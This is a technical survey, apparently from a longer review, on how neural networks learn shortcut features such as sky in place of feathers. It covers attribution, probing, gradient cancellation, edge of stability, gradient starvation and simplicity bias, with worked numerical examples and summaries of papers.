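The subtraction matters because the ideal classifier often uses the shortcut too. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, and their values have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The ideal classifier then gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. If the shortcut is right only 70% of the time, its ideal weight becomes negative, because the two features tend to err together and subtracting a little of the shortcut cancels some of the core feature's error. In both cases, the best possible classifier would fail a test that treated zero weight on the shortcut as ideal.

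Hermann and colleagues used shortcut bias to show that networks can rely more on an easily available feature than on a more predictive one, and reported a value of 0.53 for one trained network. The measure uses only the model's decisions, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. It also weights every point on the grid equally, including combinations of feature values that rarely occur in training.

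*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut and proposes one based on how a model performs when two features conflict. On Colored MNIST, even the predictor with the lowest expected loss could get a high bias score if the score uses only examples where the features conflict.

Researchers can apply a similar idea to images if they control the object and the shortcut separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes such a test on a ResNet-18. The network relied mostly on the object when a background or colour shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label, and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation grew stronger.

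### Attribution methods

Attribution methods divide a single prediction among the parts of the input. A common one, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image and changes it gradually into the real picture. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel:

attribution_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt

Here x_i is the value of pixel i, b_i is its value in the baseline, F is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. The attributions add up to the model's output on the picture minus its output on the baseline.

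The same formula works for larger features. If the logit is 2 × sky − 3 × feathers and the baseline has neither, the attributions for a picture of a bird in the sky are +2 for sky and −3 for feathers. If the output is instead sky × feathers, each feature gets 0.5, although neither has any effect without the other. The attributions also depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline always gets zero, so a black speck gets zero when the baseline is black.

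In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a model used this signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had carried it in training. For comparison, they used normal models in which fewer than 10% switched.

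Attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers knew about the signal and supplied pictures that contained it. The blur was harder to detect. Someone unaware of the signal might examine only pictures without it, and the explanations for those pictures did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of model. The maps could also highlight a signal that the model did not use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanation methods helped people who did not know about the possible signals. Among those who did know, only a method that tests concepts chosen by the user helped, and only for visible signals.

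Other results are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied how often a shortcut appeared in the training data, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. As classifiers came to rely on the shortcut, the paper's attribution method assigned less importance to the real concepts in the image. These two changes had a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. So attributions can track a shift away from the real concepts, but someone looking at a single model would still have to work out what had replaced them.

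*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for unknown shortcuts in the network's internal representation. It collects examples that the model assigns to one class, some correctly and some wrongly, and looks for shared components that are enough by themselves to produce the prediction. If the model labels both planes and some gulls "plane", the shared component might encode the sky, or it might encode a real resemblance, such as white wings, so someone still has to find out what it represents.

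### Probing and editing internal states

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a feature from those numbers. If a probe accurately predicts whether a picture contains sky, the feature is decodable at that layer, but later layers may not use it. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which deep layers contained information about shape that the networks did not consistently use to classify images.

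To test for use, researchers can erase the feature from the internal state and see whether the output changes. Suppose that the state is h = (2, 1) and a probe finds that the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) encodes sky. The amount of sky in h is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice v erases it:

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

If the network uses the first number as the logit for plane, erasing sky lowers the logit from 2 to 0.8 and the probability from 88% to 69%. Another network might compute the logit as 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. Its logit would be 1 before and after the erasure. Sky is equally decodable in the two networks, but only the first uses it.

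Amnesic probing, developed for language models, applies this idea to larger networks. One subtraction rarely removes every trace of a feature, so researchers repeatedly train a new probe and subtract the direction it finds, until linear probes do no better than chance. They then compare the model's predictions before and after these subtractions. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since any large change to the internal state may damage the predictions.

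Amnesic probing is one use of concept erasure, a family of methods for removing information about a chosen feature. Wang and Lu (2026) write in *Inference Dynamics* that these methods remove only the information that a specified type of representation can recover. Erasure that prevents every linear probe from recovering a feature may therefore leave information that a nonlinear layer can still use. Erasure can also remove too much. If sky and feathers rarely occur together in the data, the direction that best predicts sky will also carry information about feathers. Removing that direction could then harm the predictions of a model that uses only feathers.

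The same kinds of edit work on the internal state a language model computes for each word. To choose what to remove, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They set one direction's contribution to zero and measure the change in the model's predictions. If several directions encode the same feature, removing only one may have little effect.

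Such ablation tests can also show that a model's behaviour does not depend on an internal pattern that predicts it. Li and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a string, in Transformers trained on brackets. Models whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets were likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, even when ablation showed that they did not rely on those attention patterns to apply it.

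Instead of erasing a feature, researchers can replace part of the internal state with the state from a matching input that lacks the feature. Wang and Lu did this with image classifiers, using pairs of pictures with and without a cue such as the background in Waterbirds. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal states at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture. They measured the effect as

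W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit for the cue-free picture)

For example, if removing the background from the picture lowers the logit from 4 to 1, and replacing the internal states lowers it from 4 to 1.6, then W is 2.4/3 = 0.8.

Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the picture clearly changed the logit, so the model relied on the cue in all of them. Yet in 86% to 93% of these pairs, W fell to a low value and stayed low for several consecutive layers, typically starting about 60% of the way through the network. Information about the cue had usually begun to spread to other locations before then. Someone who tried the replacement only in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the background.

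### A protocol for disputed features

For a disputed feature, these ideas combine into an experiment with four conditions: the sky is present or absent, and the distinguishing feature is visible or hidden. To hide the feathers, the experimenter should blur or shrink the whole object until it gives no evidence either way. Deleting only the feathers from a clearly visible object would make it look like a plane, because every bird in the running example has feathers.

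In the set of 2,000 pictures, planes appear in 70% of those with sky and 30% of those without. For each bird picture in a held-out sample, the experimenter makes four versions, in which the bird is either clearly visible or hidden, with or without sky. The table gives the probability that each of four invented models assigns to "plane".

| Model | Bird visible, sky | Bird visible, no sky | Object hidden, sky | Object hidden, no sky |
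|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to ideal | 1% | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Always affected by sky | 40% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Never affected by sky | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfident without feathers | 1% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

The model that is always affected by the sky still labels every visible bird correctly, so on those pictures the effect appears in its probabilities but not in its labels. The overconfident model ignores the sky when feathers are visible, but in unclear pictures it gives 99% where the correct probability is 70%. An experiment that used only clear pictures would not distinguish it from the model that is close to ideal.

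The experimenter measures reliance on sky by comparing the model's logits for the same object with and without sky. For the ideal predictor, the difference is 0 when the object is visible and about 1.7 when it is hidden. Logits are more useful here than probabilities because changes near 0% and 100% are easier to see in them. An increase of about one percentage point, from 0.01% to 1%, raises the logit by 4.6, slightly more than an increase from 10% to 90%. A change of that size could decide the label when feathers are faint.

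To check calibration, the experimenter should hide the objects but keep their original backgrounds, with birds and planes in the same proportions as in training, and check pictures with and without sky separately. The model that is never affected by sky gives every hidden object a 50% probability of being a plane, which matches the overall share of planes if half the pictures have sky. But that probability is 20 points too low for pictures with sky and 20 points too high for the rest.

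Editing a picture can itself affect the output, so a control should paste each object onto a different picture of the same kind of background. Any change in the logit in this control comes from the pasting or from incidental details of the background. The experimenter should also repeat the test on planes, and on several copies of the network trained with different random seeds, since a single copy may not be typical.

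## How gradients from disagreeing examples combine

In the one-weight model above, the forecast moves towards 70% and stops there. The table shows how the pulls on the weight change as the forecast moves, for 100 pictures with sky, of which 70 show planes and 30 show birds. Each example pulls in proportion to its error, so at a forecast of p the planes pull the weight up by 70 × (1 − p) in total and the birds pull it down by 30 × p.

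| Forecast for plane | Pull of the planes | Pull of the birds | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 up | 15 down | 20 up |
| 60% | 28 up | 18 down | 10 up |
| 70% | 21 up | 21 down | 0 |
| 90% | 7 up | 27 down | 20 down |

As the forecast rises, each plane pulls less and each bird pulls more, until the two groups balance at a weight of 0.85.

The model still uses the sky when the gradients from the planes and the birds balance. If it ignored the sky, the sky's weight would be 0, and there the planes' total gradient is more than twice as large as the birds'. Training would leave the weight at 0 only if the labels were evenly split.

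At the balance point, each plane still has an error of 0.3 and each bird an error of 0.7, and these errors act on all the other weights in the model. The birds' total pull on a weight that detects feathers is 15 when the forecast is 50%, and 21 once the sky weight has settled. Using the sky therefore increases the pressure to learn feathers, at least at first.

### Coherent gradients

A network has many weights, and examples that disagree about one may agree about another. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that this explains why networks do well on new examples even when they are large enough to memorise their training sets. Suppose that the network can fit each of two examples, a and b, in two equally good ways, one of which is common to both. The sum of their gradients is

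g = g_a + 2 g_shared + g_b

The shared direction is twice as strong as the others, so the weights move furthest along it. Gradients from different examples partly cancel where they point in opposite directions. According to the hypothesis, a network first learns what many examples have in common, and fits examples individually only where it finds no common pattern.

Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by shuffling the labels of a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training examples. The networks eventually fitted every label, but they learned correctly labeled examples faster than mislabeled ones.

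Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured the agreement between the gradients g_i of m examples as

α = |average of g_i|² / average of |g_i|²

This coherence is 1 if all the gradients are identical, 1/m if they are of equal size and at right angles to one another, and 0 if they cancel. Multiplying it by m gives roughly the number of examples that each example helps, including itself.

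For the sky weight at a forecast of 50%, every gradient has size 0.5 and the average has size 0.2, so α is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 and mα is 16. A step that follows one plane's gradient helps 70 pictures and harms 30, a net gain of 40, while a step that follows one bird's gradient has a net loss of 40. The average net gain is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 = 16, which equals mα. At a forecast of 70%, α is 0.

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a version with random noise in place of the pictures. Both fitted their training sets almost perfectly. In a sample of 50,000 real pictures, each example helped about 40 others at the peak, compared with fewer than five for noise.

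AlexNet, an older network, was an exception. Its coherence on noise also reached about 40, though much later in training than on real pictures, where it peaked more than twice as high. When Chatterjee and Zielinski examined the layers separately, they found that the noise examples barely agreed in the first layer but agreed a great deal in the last ones. An average over the whole network can therefore hide disagreement in some layers.

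Changing the training procedure gives more direct evidence. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced half of the ImageNet pictures with noise and computed gradients on three small batches at a time. For each weight, they used the median of the three gradients instead of the average, which discards a large value that occurs in only one batch. The network learned the real pictures but not the noise, whereas a network trained with averages learned both. This supports the idea that memorising isolated examples depends on gradient directions that few other examples share.

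The same change could be harmful when examples disagree about a feature. If we took the median over all 100 individual sky pictures, it would always equal a plane's gradient. The birds would have no influence, and the forecast would climb towards 100%. The 70% forecast depends on averaging, which lets the minority affect the result. Other methods mask the updates that examples disagree on, which could keep the sky weight near 0.

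### Cancellation later in training

Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, objects that Chatterjee's reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, when the network still gets most examples wrong. Later, a few difficult examples can dominate the gradient. For example, if 95 pictures have errors of 0.01 and five have errors of 0.9, the 95 contribute a total of 0.95 and the five contribute 4.5.

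Carbonnelle observed such a shift in a small network trained on artificial data with two classes. He called an example difficult if it resembled the opposite class more than its own. During the first few steps, learning the easy examples raised the loss on the difficult ones. By about the sixth step, the difficult examples contributed as much to the total loss as the easy ones. Around the same time, some clusters of examples began to move opposite to the direction their own gradients favoured.

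The ImageNet measurements only partly support the objection. Apart from a brief spike in the first few steps, coherence peaked within a few passes through the data, and each example still helped about 20 others during the period when most of the drop in loss occurred. But by the end of training, each example helped only about one example, counting itself. Chatterjee and Zielinski also accept that fewer examples dominate the gradient once the network has fitted the rest, and they see this as a reason to stop training early.

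Language models show cancellation on a larger scale. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and found that the loss fell quickly at first and then slowed abruptly. They recorded how the loss changed on each token, a word or piece of a word, and measured cancellation as

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes

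D is 0 if the loss on every token moves in the same direction, and 1 if the increases and decreases in loss cancel completely. For the pulls on the sky weight, the formula gives 1 − 20/50 = 0.6 at a forecast of 50%, and 1 at a forecast of 70%.

During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make the overall improvement ten times smaller. The average size of the individual changes fell much less, from 0.75 to 0.5. So the models were still changing their predictions considerably, but mostly improving some at the expense of others. Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown, and Mircea and colleagues suggest this is because additional weights provide more directions in which tokens can agree. Their measure does not show which features the tokens disagree about.

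### When a feature is large

In the examples so far, the sky feature has a value of 1 and the weight settles smoothly. Suppose the feature instead has a value of 10, perhaps because blue fills most of the picture. The balanced weight is now 0.085. Increasing the weight by 0.1 raises the logit by 10 × 0.1 = 1, from 0.85 to 1.85, and the forecast from 70% to 86%. The loss on each plane falls from 0.36 to 0.15, while the loss on each bird rises from 1.20 to 1.99.

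What happens next depends on the step size. The table follows the forecast from 86%, using the average gradient over the sky pictures.

| Step size | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 55% | 84% | 56% | Alternates between 83% and 57% |

With the larger step size, each correction overshoots. The reason is the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. Near the balance point the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 21. Each step multiplies a small distance from the balance point by

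1 − step size × curvature

This factor is −0.05 for the smaller step size and −1.1 for the larger one, so with the larger step size the distance grows and changes sign at every step. In general, steps are stable only if step size times curvature is less than 2. In large networks, the highest curvature in any direction often grows until this product is close to 2, and the product then stays near 2. This regime is called the edge of stability.

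This behaviour may not be visible in the overall loss. If only 1% of the training pictures had sky, the sky feature would contribute a curvature of 0.21 instead of 21, and both step sizes would be stable. But curvature increases with the square of the feature's magnitude, so making the feature ten times as large would bring the curvature back to 21.

### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski found evidence of such swings in real networks. They used gradient descent on the whole training set, recorded the loss on every example, and selected the examples whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step. They then looked through these examples and grouped those that appeared to share a feature.

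Rosenfeld and Risteski found groups of examples that came in pairs, with a shared feature but different labels. In CIFAR-10, one pair was planes against blue sky and other things against blue sky. Another was cars and trucks, which share wheels and headlights. A third was cars and other subjects in pictures with a lot of red, and a fourth was frogs and other subjects in pictures with a grassy texture. They call the shared features opposing signals because a step that lowers the loss on one group raises it by a similar amount on the other.

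They found similar pairs in text by training GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next token. After a colon, some passages continued with a new line and others with the word "the". In another pair, the full stop came before the closing quotation mark in some passages and after it in others. The right prediction depends on the rest of the passage, but a model that has learned only about the colon has to divide its probability between the two continuations.

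In each pair of groups, one group's loss rose as the other's fell. During some phases of training, these swings grew until the loss on the whole training set jumped. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained on small random batches, as is usual in practice, the swings continued but were less regular, because a batch may contain more of one group than the other.

Rosenfeld and Risteski identified the groups by inspection and give no formal definition of a feature or an outlier. Selecting examples by their change in loss guarantees that their losses change a lot, but not that the examples share a visible feature or form opposing pairs. To let readers judge the groupings, they published unsorted samples for several networks and random seeds. They suggest that future work could group examples automatically, such as by how their losses move together.

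Rosenfeld and Risteski explain the swings by picturing the loss as a valley. Moving across it in one direction strengthens the link between sky and plane, which lowers the loss on planes and raises it on other images that contain sky. Early in training, the network moves to the valley floor, where the two groups balance. As it moves along the floor and learns other features, the sky feature also grows in magnitude, which makes the walls steeper. Eventually the steps are too large for the valley, and the network bounces from wall to wall. Then either the sky feature shrinks, which flattens the valley, or the network jumps to a different region. They describe this account as incomplete.

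They argue that the swings weaken the feature, because after a step that favours one group, the larger errors of the other group dominate the gradient. We can see how this might work by adding an earlier weight, s, to the example with a feature of 10, so that the logit is 10 × s × w. The gradient for s is proportional to w, which is larger when the forecast is too high than when it is too low, so s is pushed down more strongly than it is pushed up. If s starts at 1 and the forecast at 83%, two steps of size 0.1 reduce s to about 0.98. As this continues, the curvature falls and the swings die out.

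In this small model, however, w grows to compensate for the smaller s, so the forecast returns to 70% and depends on the feature as much as before. That dependence falls only if another feature predicts the labels. This fits the experiment with the sky-coloured block described earlier, in which the response to sky shrank slowly while the network came to rely on other features. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the response shrank sooner and the swings ended earlier.

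### Noise and opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski distinguish opposing signals, which are large features that pull groups of examples in opposite directions, from noise, which they define as variation in the input that is of little use for predicting the label. Training weakens noise that is unrelated to the label, but it keeps opposing signals and may amplify them until the network has learned better features.

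Suppose that a smudge on the lens appears in half of the sky pictures, 35 of planes and 15 of birds. The labels of the smudged pictures then disagree just as much as those of all the sky pictures. When the forecast from sky alone is 70%, the planes pull the smudge's weight up by 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the birds pull it down by 15 × 0.7 = 10.5, so the pulls cancel. With small steps, the weights on sky and the smudge both rise at first, but the smudge's weight then returns to 0 while the sky's weight settles at 0.85, because the smudge adds no information about the label beyond what sky provides.

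Early in training, learning a large feature such as sky may also be the fastest way to reduce the loss. If that feature quickly fits most examples, the remaining errors are small, which may slow the learning of other features. This effect is called gradient starvation.

The mathematical support for this distinction is limited. Rosenfeld and Risteski analyze a two-layer linear network in which the opposing signal pulls equally hard in both directions, so the best weight on it is 0. They prove that the highest curvature first falls and then rises as the network learns the other features. They do not prove that the swings follow, although they observe them in simulations. The model also has no partly useful features, such as a sky that indicates a plane 70% of the time, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

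Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained small networks on 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks. Before training, they defined four groups of 50 pictures within this set: typical ones, ones near the boundary between the classes, ones shifted far from their class, and typical ones with the wrong label. When a network reached the edge of stability, they copied it and halved the copy's step size, which took the copy out of that regime.

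With squared-error loss, the network that stayed at the edge learned the shifted and mislabelled pictures faster than the copy did, but the typical and boundary pictures more slowly. The advantage for the shifted pictures largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues shifted each one in a random direction instead of a common one. They conclude that a group benefits from staying at the edge if its gradients line up with the direction of highest curvature and remain large.

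With log loss, large steps helped only with the mislabelled pictures, because the gradients of the shifted ones shrank once the network classified them confidently. Large steps can therefore help a network fit examples that contradict their neighbours, even when their labels are wrong. The experiments used small networks and full-batch training, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

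Gradients can also cancel without any overshooting. In the language models that Mircea and colleagues studied, curvature along the direction of each step fell during the slowdown, so they ruled out overshooting as its cause. Opposing gradients alone are therefore not evidence that a network is overshooting. This doesn't contradict the swings in GPT-2, which concern particular groups of tokens.

### When a layer makes examples identical

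In the extreme case, a network loses every feature that could distinguish the examples. *Conflicting Bundles* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2020) studied layers that map differently labelled inputs to the same point. Later layers must then give these inputs the same prediction.

For one example, the gradient for the last layer's weights is (p − y) × a, where a is the list of numbers that the layer receives. If a is the same for 70 planes and 30 birds, the sum is

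(100p − 70) × a

This is 0 when p is 70%, whatever the pictures show. Peer and colleagues call a group of examples that a layer has merged a "bundle", and they call the bundle "conflicting" if the examples' labels differ. Their test counts two examples as merged if the difference between them is too small to register in the computer's arithmetic when it updates the weights.

The effect appeared in a small network trained on an easy two-class problem. From one set of starting weights, the network reached almost 100% accuracy. From another set, chosen so that a layer merged all the examples, it gave each class a probability of 50%. When 66% of the examples belonged to the first class, its probability for that class settled at 66%.

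The same thing happened in very deep networks without special starting weights. In a convolutional network with 120 layers, every example that Peer and colleagues sampled ended up in one bundle, and accuracy was no better than chance. In a 100-layer network, the examples started out distinct, and conflicts appeared only after the first passes through the data. Narrow layers made conflicts more likely, and later layers could not fully undo them.

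Peer and colleagues found no conflicting bundles in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Even if a layer produces the same numbers for a plane and a bird, adding their different inputs keeps the results different, so later layers can still learn to use the feathers.

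## Why networks prefer easily extracted features

Even a network that keeps its inputs distinct may learn the sky long before it learns the feathers. Take 1,000 pictures, half of planes and half of birds, in which feathers indicate the right label every time and sky does so 95% of the time. Code each feature as positive when it indicates a plane and negative when it indicates a bird, with a size of 1 for feathers and a for sky. At the start of training every forecast is 50%, so every example has an error of 0.5. A step of size η then changes each feature's contribution to the logit by

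sky: η × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × a² = 0.45a²η

feathers: η × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5η

A feature's size counts twice because it scales both the gradient and the effect of the weight on the logit. If the two features have the same size, the contribution of feathers grows slightly faster. If sky is three times as large, its contribution grows eight times as fast, even though 50 pictures contradict it. Making sky perfectly predictive would raise its speed by only a ninth, while increasing its size can raise the speed without limit.

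*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Early in training, such a network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features and α is how often the shortcut agrees with the label.

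A feature's early advantage in training may not last. In a linear model, a smaller weight can compensate for a larger feature, so the size of the sky feature doesn't affect the lowest loss the model can reach. We need experiments to find out whether networks with hidden layers also correct the early imbalance.

### Predictivity against availability

Hermann and colleagues studied this with the synthetic data described earlier. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9. To make the shortcut more available, they amplified it by a factor of up to 64 relative to the core feature. As before, a network's bias is how much more it relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does.

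When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut when trained on the same data, in which the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times. The bias also grew when the researchers passed the core feature through additional layers of a random network, which made it harder to recover.

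The bias also depended on nonlinearity. A hidden layer normally applies a nonlinear function to its results, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When Hermann and colleagues left this function out, the network computed just a weighted sum of its inputs, and the bias was small. With ReLU units, a single hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias.

The same pattern appeared in pictures that each contained a circle and a square. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut feature, and the square's colour encoded the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew larger. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even though it was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

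Hermann and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which the bird's appearance matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on these pictures. These changes affect how easily a network can use the background, so the improvements support availability as the explanation more directly than the fall in accuracy does.

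Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in the scale of each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a two-layer ReLU network, the more available feature has the greater influence if

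a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

Here a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's centre from zero, which is larger for more predictive features. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has μ = 1.28. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has μ = 1.04, so it needs 1.24 times the core feature's amplification for the network to prefer it. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.7 needs 2.4 times the core feature's amplification.

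These thresholds depend on several approximations, including a simplified kernel and very little variation within each class. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. The experiments are stronger evidence that the bias is large enough to matter.

### Gradient starvation

Learning one feature can also slow the learning of another. In the example with 1,000 pictures, suppose the network so far uses only the sky, which adds m to the margin of the 950 majority pictures and subtracts m from the margin of the 50 minority pictures. Each picture pulls on the weight for feathers in proportion to its error. The last column gives the total pull if the sky indicated the correct label for all 1,000 pictures.

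| m | Pull of the majority | Pull of the minority | Total pull towards feathers | Total pull without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 25 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 255 | 37 | 292 | 269 |
| 2 | 113 | 44 | 157 | 119 |
| 2.94 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 50 |

As the network learns the sky, its error on the majority pictures shrinks, leaving less for feathers to correct. Each exception pulls harder towards feathers, but there are too few exceptions to offset this. The sky weight stops growing at m = 2.94, where the forecast from sky alone is 95%. By then the pull towards feathers has fallen by four fifths. Without exceptions, the sky weight would keep growing and the pull would approach zero.

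In the earlier example with 70 planes and 30 birds, using the sky increased the pull towards feathers because the feathers weight was active only for birds, and every bird was an exception. Here, most of the examples from which the network could learn about feathers belong to the majority.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Each feature j has a strength, s_j, and the trained network has a response to it, z_j. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

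dz_2 / d(s_1²) < 0

Strengthening feature 1 reduces the final response to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. The paper proves this for a linearised network with log loss when two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem does not separate their effects.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a small change in the data can change which features a network uses. Two classes of points formed interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points and largely ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser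 and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curve.

To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows has no error left from which to learn chess. According to the paper, learning the arrows is fine as long as the network also learns chess. Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature remains reliable, because it may keep a network from fitting weaker patterns that occur by chance.

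### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation describes how learning one feature hinders learning another. Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of training to produce simple functions. Researchers had often used it to explain why networks do well on new examples, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore better features.

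They defined the simplicity of a feature as the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to use it. A linear feature needs one piece, a threshold that separates low values in one class from high values in the other. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate as the value increases, so a feature with seven slabs needs six pieces. Both classes can have the same average value, in which case the feature has no linear relationship with the label that the network could learn in its first training steps, even though the feature determines every label.

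In one experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature that was right 95% of the time with many seven-slab features that were always right. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% test accuracy, so they could learn the slabs. Networks trained with it scored about 95%. Shuffling the linear feature's values among the examples reduced these networks' accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the slab values had no effect. Trying other step sizes, batch sizes and settings did not change the result.

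The networks reached between 98% and 99.9% accuracy on the training examples, which is higher than the linear feature alone allows. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples. This may explain why they did not learn the slabs from the exceptions, since an exception contributes little to the gradient once a network has memorised it.

The preference was just as strong in pictures that paired an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy from the digits, and replacing the photographs had no effect on their outputs, so they remained confident even when the photograph contradicted the digit. Yet one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

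Later work suggests that this extreme result is avoidable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits these paired pictures and describes a way to find networks that do use the photographs. The choice of optimiser also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly. On digit pictures with an added pixel as a shortcut, SGD did better when the pixel was faint because it mainly learned the digit, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright because it learned the digit alongside the pixel.

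The amount of data may also affect which features a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the length of a rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. Suppose a rule based on feathers takes 1,000 bits more to describe than one based on sky. If the sky rule is right 95% of the time, its corrections take about 0.29 bits per example, so the feathers rule gives a shorter total from around 3,500 examples. In tests on partly synthetic data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can also make a complex but unreliable feature worth learning, so it is not always better.

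Researchers use "simple" in different senses. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, distinguishes two lines of research. One finds that networks first learn the average input of each class, then how input values vary together, and later more complicated statistics. The other finds that they learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. Neither finding implies the other. The paper also raises the possibility that networks just favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data.

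### A shortcut that competes with exclusive-or

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) track how an easy and a hard feature compete during training. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so the core feature, which is the hard one, is an exclusive-or. The third number is the shortcut, the easy feature. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, which make up a share λ of the data. The remaining numbers are random.

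The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on log loss. It receives new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions. As in the example of sky and feathers, the ideal predictor gains nothing from the shortcut.

Training begins with a very short phase in which the signs of the weights align. Each hidden unit has an input weight on the shortcut and an output weight, and the unit helps classify the majority of examples only if these have the same sign. If the signs differ at first, the input weight quickly changes sign.

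The weight on the shortcut then grows exponentially. The exclusive-or signal grows at a similar relative rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions on typical examples follow the shortcut alone.

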